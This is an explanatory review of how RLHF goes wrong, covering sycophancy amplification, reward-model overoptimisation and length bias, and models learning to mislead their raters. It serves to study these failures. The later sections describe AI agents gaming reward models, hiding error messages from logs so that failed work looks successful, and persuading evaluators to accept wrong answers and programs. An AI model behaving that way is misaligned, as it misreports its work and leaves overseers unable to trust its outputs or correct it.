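Suppose the starting policy agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one in 60% of comparisons. Suppose also that all agreeing answers have the same reward, as do all correcting answers. The Bradley-Terry reward gap between the two kinds of answer is then log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If correcting answers have a reward of 0, then at pressure 1, M₁ is 1.5, M₀ is 1 and Z is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.15. Agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.15, or 9 percentage points, to 39%. At pressure 5, M₁ is 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and agreement reaches 76%. The second row of the table applies the same calculation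 to a policy that agrees only 1% of the time before training.

| Agreement before training | Pressure 1 | Pressure 5 | Pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

The factor p × (1 − p) explains the difference between the rows. A starting policy that almost always corrects the claim produces few agreeing answers for training to reinforce, so moderate pressure does little harm. Training does the most harm on questions where the starting policy sometimes agrees with the claim and sometimes corrects it.

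When pressure is weak, exp(k × r) is close to 1 + k × r, and agreement changes by roughly k × p × (1 − p) times the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. In the example, this gives 8.5 points at pressure 1, close to the exact 9. So, to a first approximation, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

Strong pressure can break this rule, because the exponential gives great weight to rare answers with very high scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of correcting answers score 0 and 10% score 3. Correcting answers average only 0.3, so weak pressure increases agreement, from 30% to 34% at pressure 0.5. At pressure 2, the few high-scoring corrections outweigh the agreeing answers, and agreement drops to 7%. If a few sycophantic answers had the extreme scores instead, strong pressure would increase agreement.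 Sharma and colleagues' best-of-32 test and their reinforcement learning differed in starting model, prompts and pressure, so under this theory they could have moved sycophancy in different directions.

The reward gap comes from raters' choices in mixed pairs, which compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one. If those choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap equals the average, over mixed pairs, of the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer.

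The gap can be negative even when agreement wins most mixed pairs. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each win 60% of their mixed pairs, and the other 10% each win only 1%. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs overall, but its average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or −0.09. Agreeing answers therefore score slightly lower on average, and weak training pressure reduces agreement. The worked example avoids this by giving all agreeing answers the same reward.

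Real choices never fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues show that agreeing answers still score higher as long as the bias in mixed pairs is large compared with the reward model's prediction error. If the relevant probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.405 guarantees this when the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by less than 3.6 percentage points on average.

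Best-of-N follows a similar rule but uses an answer's rank instead of its exponentiated reward, so the size of the reward gap can matter less than it does in training. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly higher than every correcting one, best-of-N returns an agreeing answer whenever it samples at least one. With a 30% starting rate, sampling four answers raises agreement to 76%.

Raters may favour agreement because they find an agreeable answer more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake and reward the answer that matches their own belief. In the second case, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having someone else judge the answers would produce less sycophantic models, but they did not test this.

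### Testing the reward gap

The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. To test whether the mechanism appears in practice, Shapira and colleagues used questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set in which the user suggests an answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they had a model generate 128 answers, half under an instruction to support the user's position and half under an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

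The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often when the prompt challenged the model's earlier answer than when it suggested an answer. The share was similar for all three reward models, so increasing model size within this range did not remove the problem.

The researchers then split the prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher, and ran best-of-N with a different language model from the one that had produced the test answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. The second model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

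The result supports the mechanism and suggests that the gap could be a warning sign before training, but the test was not very demanding. The same reward model measured the gap and chose the answers, so the two were bound to match to some extent. The instructions may also have made agreeing answers more encouraging or less hedged, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts contained no false belief. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The three reward models are also small compared with those that leading developers use.

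OpenAI attributed the sycophancy of its April 2025 GPT-4o update to training that put too much weight on short-term feedback, which is consistent with this account.

### A penalty for agreement

If the reward gap drives the increase, subtracting it from the reward should stop the increase. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that prevents sycophancy from rising above the starting policy's level. When the user's belief is false, the reward becomes

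r − λ × A, with λ = max(0, log(M₁/M₀) / k)

where A is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. In the worked example λ is 0.405 at every pressure, exactly the size of the gap, and agreement stays at 30%. Of all policies that agree no more than the starting policy does, the one this penalty produces has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF result, so it keeps as much as possible of what training would otherwise have taught.

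Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take too much computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so the researchers also derive a single average penalty, which will be too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others. They did not train a model with either the per-prompt or the average penalty. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found that best-of-N then selected fewer sycophantic answers.

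Penalizing sycophancy requires a detector that can tell whether the user is wrong and whether the answer agrees with them. This relocates the difficulty, because a developer who could reliably identify false beliefs would already have much of what the raters lacked. Agreement is also hard to detect, because users often imply their views and an answer can endorse a view through what it leaves out. Training against an imperfect detector also rewards the policy for the kinds of agreement that the detector misses.

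Different kinds of sycophancy may also produce similar text. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three hypothesised modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, while the model's internal activations separated the modes perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards. Detectors that use activations might therefore allow more precise corrections than detectors that use answers, although the agreement penalty only requires recognising agreement, whatever its mode.

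### How much comes from pretraining

Some researchers have argued that human feedback gets too much of the blame for sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. A Google team led by Jerry Wei found the same tendency in base versions of PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters, and found that instruction tuning increased it. However, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy.

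The amplification formula allows for a contribution from pretraining. If the starting policy never agrees with a false claim, p is 0 and pressure cannot create agreement. Pretraining and imitation produce some agreeing answers, and the reward then makes them more or less common.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a better account of the conflicting results. They point out that whether a model changes its answer depends both on how far a user's claim moves it and on how firmly it held the answer. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and the user's wrong answer 30%. The log-odds in favour of the right answer are 0.5, so a claim that lowers them by 1 makes the model switch. If a trained version gives the same answers 90% and 5%, the log-odds are 2.9, and it keeps its answer even if the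 claim lowers them by 2. Counting changed answers would make the trained model look less sycophantic, although the claim moved it twice as far.

The researchers measured both quantities at 13 training checkpoints of open models, including OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before each question and varied who made it. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. Later training mostly made the models firmer and changed the size of the differences between sources.

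Giving in during a conversation had a different origin. Base models largely kept their answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its base model did, at every level of confidence. When the objection named another answer, most of the later models gave up high-confidence answers almost as often as low-confidence ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, since a model weighing evidence would give up high-confidence answers less often.

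Some of the later checkpoints were trained only to imitate example answers, so raters' comparisons can't be the sole cause. The evidence on base models isn't settled. Yao and colleagues cite other work in which base models with 3–4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers when challenged. The models they tested themselves have about 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered with single letters, which makes the probabilities easy to read but differs from how people use a chatbot.

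### Sycophancy in current models

Recent models still defer to false claims, though to very different degrees. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna from OpenAI and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic on difficult multiple-choice questions. The study kept only the questions that a model answered correctly, then added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied the claim's source. The models followed the claim more often when a user made it than when a neutral third party did, and far more often when it came from an expert or a lookup tool. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

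The researchers also tested whether models agreed in order to please the reader. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would, and that its score depended on accuracy in both cases. The user's false belief had about the same effect under both conditions. This counts against the idea that a model knows the right answer and hides it from the user. The result is still consistent with the amplification theory, in which training can make agreement more frequent without giving the model a motive to please. A preference among raters could most easily explain one part of the effect, the extra weight that models gave to users over neutral third parties.

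In a further comparison, the model had first answered half the questions wrongly, and for these the added claim was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. Many of those suggestions were right, so these figures are not error rates. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates rose to 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was much less likely to adopt a wrong suggestion, but also much less likely to adopt a correct one.

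Attempts to reduce sycophancy also made models less responsive to reliable sources. Instructions not to defer to the user reduced deference to both users and reliable sources, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across the leading models. In open models, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad set to zero a tiny set of internal weights that supported sycophancy. Performance on standard benchmarks stayed largely intact, but the models became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Penalizing agreement only with false beliefs would avoid this in principle, but if the detector of false beliefs were unreliable, the penalty could teach a model to be stubborn.

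These results can't be compared with the 2023 figures to show a trend. Yao and colleagues report that chat models in earlier studies dropped a correct answer under pressure on 10% to 80% of questions, depending on the model and the wording of the challenge. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five ways of measuring sycophancy and note that existing research does not evaluate whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

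## How training exploits flaws in the reward model

Sycophancy begins with a preference that raters really have, but training can also go wrong when every comparison is correct. The reward model learns from the outputs of earlier policies, and training then moves the policy towards outputs that were not in the reward model's training data. This casts doubt on the reduction's third and fourth assumptions, that the reward model predicts judgements on new outputs and that training does not push the policy towards outputs for which those predictions are wrong.

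In a test by Christiano and colleagues, Pong agents learned to rally forever when their reward model was trained only on early comparisons. A program that knew the game's true score made the comparisons, so rater error played no part. A beginner at Pong loses many points and scores few, so the early clips probably gave the reward model much more information about losing points than about winning them, and an endless rally loses none. The standard version of the method kept adding comparisons during training, but the rate halved each time an agent's total playing time doubled.

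Reward-model exploitation, also called overoptimisation, occurs when the reward model's score goes up but the policy gets no better at the true goal. In Pong, anyone can spot it by watching the game or checking the score. A chatbot's answers have no true score to check, so researchers had to build a substitute.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed to know the quality of far more answers than they could pay people to judge. They instead treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. On 90,000 of these comparisons, they trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one of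 the smaller models, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and measured the gold scores of its answers. They set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and measured gains in standard deviations.

The small model's score kept rising as optimisation went on. The gold score rose at first, then fell.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which the small model scored almost four times as high as the sponge and the gold model scored at −0.34. Single questions don't follow a clean trend, but averages over many questions do. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

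best-of-N: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α mostly sets how fast the score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the climb bends downwards. Both depend on the reward model. To see where the best-of-N curve peaks, take the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25. The curve's slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β), or 2. The gold score there is α²/(4β), or 1. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

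| Answers drawn per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Four draws give nearly two-thirds of the possible gain, and the decline after the peak is slow. With these constants, the gain would fall to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million draws.

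The gold score in reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the score at the peak is β × d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, with a score of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the score to 1.79. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α, so a modest improvement in the reward model allowed much more training before the score declined. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where it gives an infinite slope.

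The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data only up to 1,000 draws, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the small reward model's own score. This is inconvenient for developers, who in ordinary training see the reward model's score but have no gold score to compare it with.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to reach the same gold score, because it also changes the policy in ways that don't affect the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

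### Why the true score falls

Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain the decline. Suppose the reward model's score equals the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. When an answer scores above average, the excess is on average split between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. Higher-scoring answers are therefore still better on average, though by less than the difference in score.

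Gao and colleagues attribute the loss mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra text stops helping.

Optimising against an imperfect reward model does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount, which does no harm because the model still ranks answers perfectly. The paper also cites work on best-of-N and similar methods that found conditions under which quality improves throughout, falls from the beginning, or falls and then recovers. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation selects. Automatic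 checks can have such errors too. In one of the paper's cases, a revised prompt raised a score for how well explanations matched the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating their wording, but the system got no better at identifying defects.

The gold model's scores can also differ from human judgment. On the riddle about holes, the best of 30,000 answers was a sentence about potholes, and the gold model scored it above "A sponge", though few people would. Gao and colleagues say that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, such as when an answer fools both the raters and the reward model. They also doubt that the curves would hold for policies that could actively manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

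### How much more data helps

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training once on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

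Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They start from the fact that if the true scores of answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of N answers is about σ × √(2 log N) above average when N is large. Choosing the best of N produces a KL divergence of roughly log N nats, so the true score can rise about as fast as the square root of the KL divergence. The same limit applies to any other way of choosing answers.

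The labels set a second limit. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers. If a fraction p of these are relevant to a given prompt, about 2pM candidates remain about which anything is known, and no method can expect to do better than the best of them. Together the limits give

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence. With 100,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, the logarithm is 7.6, so this model offers no reason to let the policy move further than 7.6 nats. The proof that a policy can come close to the limit uses a reward model that makes the best possible use of its labels. With such a model, the true score levels off after that point. Real reward models use their labels less well, which leaves room for a decline.

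Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest reward model, a straight-line fit to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M itself. The square-root fit was clearly better than the log M fit only for the larger reward models. The pattern held when random noise flipped a third of the labels.

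If the rule is right, each further gain takes many more labels. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 40%, and raising it by another 40% would take more than 50 billion. The evidence doesn't yet cover human raters or policies trained with reinforcement learning. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy.

### Answer length

The curves show that policies find flaws in reward models, but not which flaws. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined answer length. Earlier researchers had seen answers get longer during RLHF and had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the learning algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers from WebGPT (an OpenAI question-answering system), upvotes on the technical forum Stack Exchange, and an automatically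 generated set of conversations called RLCD.

For their main measurement, they sorted answers from before and after training into groups of similar length and compared the average reward within each group. Any gain within a group must come from something other than length. They then replaced the learned reward with a formula that measured only how close an answer came to a target length, and trained new policies on it.

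| Comparisons | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the policy before reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, nearly all of the increase in reward came from writing longer answers. On every dataset, a formula that could not distinguish a good answer from a bad one did about as well as the reward model.

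The judges in these comparisons were OpenAI models imitating human annotators, and they may favour long answers. But length alone gave little or no advantage. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers gave longer text than the length-only reward did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. Without the KL penalty, the length-only policy won 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more description. Some of the improvement may be real, since longer answers can be better, but a rise in reward or win rate is weak evidence that the reward model has learned what makes an answer good.

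Singhal and colleagues could weaken the length effect, sometimes with little loss of quality, but they could not remove it. Rescaling the rewards during training shortened WebGPT answers to 128 tokens, and the judges liked them about as much as the ordinary policy's. Tripling the KL penalty shortened the answers to 120 tokens, but the judges then preferred the ordinary policy's answers 55% of the time. They also rebalanced the comparisons so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is little better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation barely moved. Another change to the reward model's training worked better, lowering the correlation on all three datasets, to 0.35 on WebGPT, with no loss of accuracy.

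Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons have no separate reward model, but they show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true score and found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted well, and that their best-of-N curve, which is quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that quality under these methods can start to decline before training has finished its first pass through the comparisons.

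### What the KL penalty can and cannot prevent

The KL penalty is the standard defence, though Gao and colleagues found that its effect resembled stopping training early. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. The learning algorithm also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, and this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty. They could not explain why.

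Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty can guarantee good results. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They treat the reward as true quality plus an error and show that the answer depends on how common extreme errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a large value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

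Suppose the reward model's error on the starting policy's answers exceeds t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy-tailed distribution. A new policy can give answers with errors above 1,000 on one prompt in 100 and otherwise behave as before, which raises its average reward by at least 10 points. The table compares this policy with one that uses even rarer and larger errors, and with the same two policies when errors exceed t with probability exp(−t), which is light-tailed.

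| Errors used | How often | Rise in average reward | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | at least 10 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | at least 10 | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

If the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, the policy can get the same reward with less and less KL divergence by using ever rarer and more extreme errors. Almost all of its answers stay the same, so they are no better. No KL penalty, however strong, rules out such a policy. With a light tail, the same reward still requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes true quality rise without limit.

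The theorem shows that bad policies exist under heavy tails, but not that training finds them. The researchers think training would more likely keep increasing both reward and KL divergence. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for inputs with unusually high scores found nothing worth exploiting, since a policy that produced the best of these inputs 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward for 13 nats of KL divergence.

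But errors that are light-tailed and independent of an answer's quality should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors do depend on quality. In one of their examples, errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for mediocre answers, so strict selection picks mediocre answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. If so, the KL penalty can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does. Alternatively, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or a better search might find extreme scores in the open ones too.

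Capping the reward removes its heavy tails, but it can introduce a new mistake where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would get no extra reward for gains beyond the cap and no extra penalty for losses beyond it.

### Fresh labels and multiple reward models

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes attacks the cause of the Pong failure directly. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve predicts for it. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, every round starts again at the steep part of the curve, and the final gold score is

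d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, a single round gives 1.2 and two rounds give 2.6. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. New labels also don't reduce the ordinary noise that makes gains smaller than the reward model predicts.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds on a small scale, with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of raters. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds, but for most versions of the method the gains diminished after three rounds, and every version still showed a small amount of overoptimisation after four.

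Wolf and colleagues found that training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than training it on a fixed-size sample, although training takes more compute each round. Starting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far training could go. Continuing from a later policy often failed to undo exploitation learned in an early round, so new labels may not correct the policy if the first reward model was bad enough.

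Combining several reward models can also limit the effect of one model's mistake. The 2017 system already averaged three, but one very high score can easily distort an average. If five reward models score a good answer at 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.2, and a bad one at 8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the bad answer has the higher average, 2.4 against 2.0. Taking the lowest score instead gives 1.8 for the good answer and 1 for the bad one, so the good answer ranks higher.

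*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this kind of cautious scoring in a setup like Gao and colleagues' and found that it reduced overoptimisation and improved performance, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The method doesn't need a larger pretrained model, so it takes fewer resources than scaling up the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) state in the title of a later paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

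Taking the minimum of five reward models' scores helps only where the models make different mistakes. Models that start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons are likely to share some mistakes. If the raters preferred long or confident answers, all five models will have learned that preference, and even the lowest score for such an answer will be too high.

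## When a model learns to mislead the people who rate it

New comparisons can help correct reward-model exploitation as long as raters reject the outputs that the reward model overrates. But training can also find bad outputs that raters approve of. New comparisons then make the problem worse, because each one correctly records that raters prefer the bad output.

Deception of raters is learned behaviour that makes bad outputs look good to the people judging them, whether or not the model intends it. It often gives raters a new false belief, typically that the model has done a job it hasn't done, whereas sycophancy relies on a belief they already hold.

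In an early case from the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand hovered between the camera and an object instead of grasping it. Raters could not judge depth from a flat picture, so they rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp the object. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make distances easier to estimate.

A policy can learn this trick without a plan or any knowledge of cameras. If it moves roughly at random, it will sometimes put the hand in line with the object. Raters mistake some of those clips for grasps, and training makes the movement more common. The researchers could fix this easily because they spotted the trick and knew what information the raters lacked. Both the trick and the missing information are harder to identify when the output is a long report or a thousand lines of log.

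### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what the policy does. Almost everything else in their setup is ideal, with a single rater who has fixed preferences and can make unlimited comparisons. The rater assigns a probability to each thing that might have happened out of sight and compares outputs by their expected value, with the usual Bradley-Terry noise.

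From such a rater, the reward model learns how good each episode appears to be. Lang and colleagues call the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value the overestimation error, and the amount by which it falls short the underestimation error. Averaged over everything a policy does,

apparent performance = true performance + overestimation − underestimation

Ordinary RLHF selects the policy that appears to perform best. If that policy is not the best by the true goal, and the truly best policy does not appear best, then switching from the truly best policy to the selected one raises apparent performance and lowers true performance. Overestimation must therefore rise, underestimation must fall, or both. Lang and colleagues name these two effects.

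- *Deceptive inflation*: raters overestimate the policy more than they would overestimate the truly best one, and the policy appears to perform better.
- *Overjustification*: raters underestimate the policy less than they would underestimate the truly best one, but the policy performs worse.

Overjustification is less familiar. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

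The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, because the error is already in the raters' comparisons.

### An agent that hides an error message

One of Lang and colleagues' examples shows both failures. An agent installs software by typing commands, and the rater sees only the log. Installing a graphics driver earns 1 point. The agent can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics processors, which adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. The example doesn't specify how much the rater dislikes a hidden failure, so this section assumes a penalty 1 point larger than for a visible one.

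Suppose a rater sees nothing about CUDA in the log and thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried. The rater then values the log at (−5 + 1)/2 = −2.

| What happens after the driver installs | What the log shows about CUDA | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error visible | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
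| Agent stops without trying | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

If the installation works half the time, an agent that leaves errors visible averages (11 − 4)/2, or 3.5 points, and the rater sees the same average. An agent that hides errors averages 3 points but appears to average 4.5. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, and the rater overestimates its average by 1.5 points.

A little more suspicion from the rater would not change this. If the rater believes a silent log has probability s of hiding a failure, the log appears to be worth 1 − 6s. That is less than the −4 of a visible failure only when s exceeds 5/6 (about 83%), so below that level of suspicion the model still gets a better rating by hiding its errors.

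Too much suspicion from the rater causes overjustification. Suppose that CUDA installs only one time in ten, so the best choice is to stop after the driver and keep the 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. Attempting the installation openly is worth 0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 4, or −2.5, on average. RLHF teaches the agent to attempt an installation that usually fails, because the rater scores a visible failure higher than an unexplained silence.

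Lang and colleagues also trained simulated agents on this example, and the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the point the formula predicts.

To correct for the rater's partial view, the researchers built the rater's beliefs into the reward model's training. They tested this method on four cases in which ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. It found the best policy in three, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed on the hidden error with the evenly divided rater. There, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers can learn from comparisons only how the rater values those two outcomes on average. A reward function that gives a huge bonus for success with errors suppressed can fit every comparison perfectly.

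The correction also relocates the difficulty, because it requires knowing accurately what the rater believes on seeing each output. The researchers knew this only because their rater was a program.

### An experiment with human evaluators

The theorem describes the best policy under ideal conditions, and real training may never reach it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether an ordinary RLHF pipeline makes a model better at convincing people without making it better at its task.

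The experiments used two tasks with known right answers. The question-answering task came from QuALITY, a dataset in which each question concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The programming task came from a benchmark called APPS. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

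Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the questions with two reward models. The task-specific one imitated judgements from an earlier study in which people assessed answers and arguments with no time limit. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they first ran a pilot study of how people check code. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded their 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model for any program that passed the two easiest of the problem's own tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with individual evaluators' judgements, which was close to the correlation between evaluators (0.63) and higher than that between true correctness and evaluators' judgements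 (0.49).

Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 evaluators for the questions through the freelancing site Upwork. All were native English speakers with experience of this kind of reading. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each question, during which they could consult the passage, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They stated how confident they were that the output was correct, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements. Nobody saw the same question twice or knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

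The study covered 250 problems per task. The table's last column gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
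| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. With the task-specific reward, evaluators judged incorrectly on 58.5% of questions, which is worse than chance.

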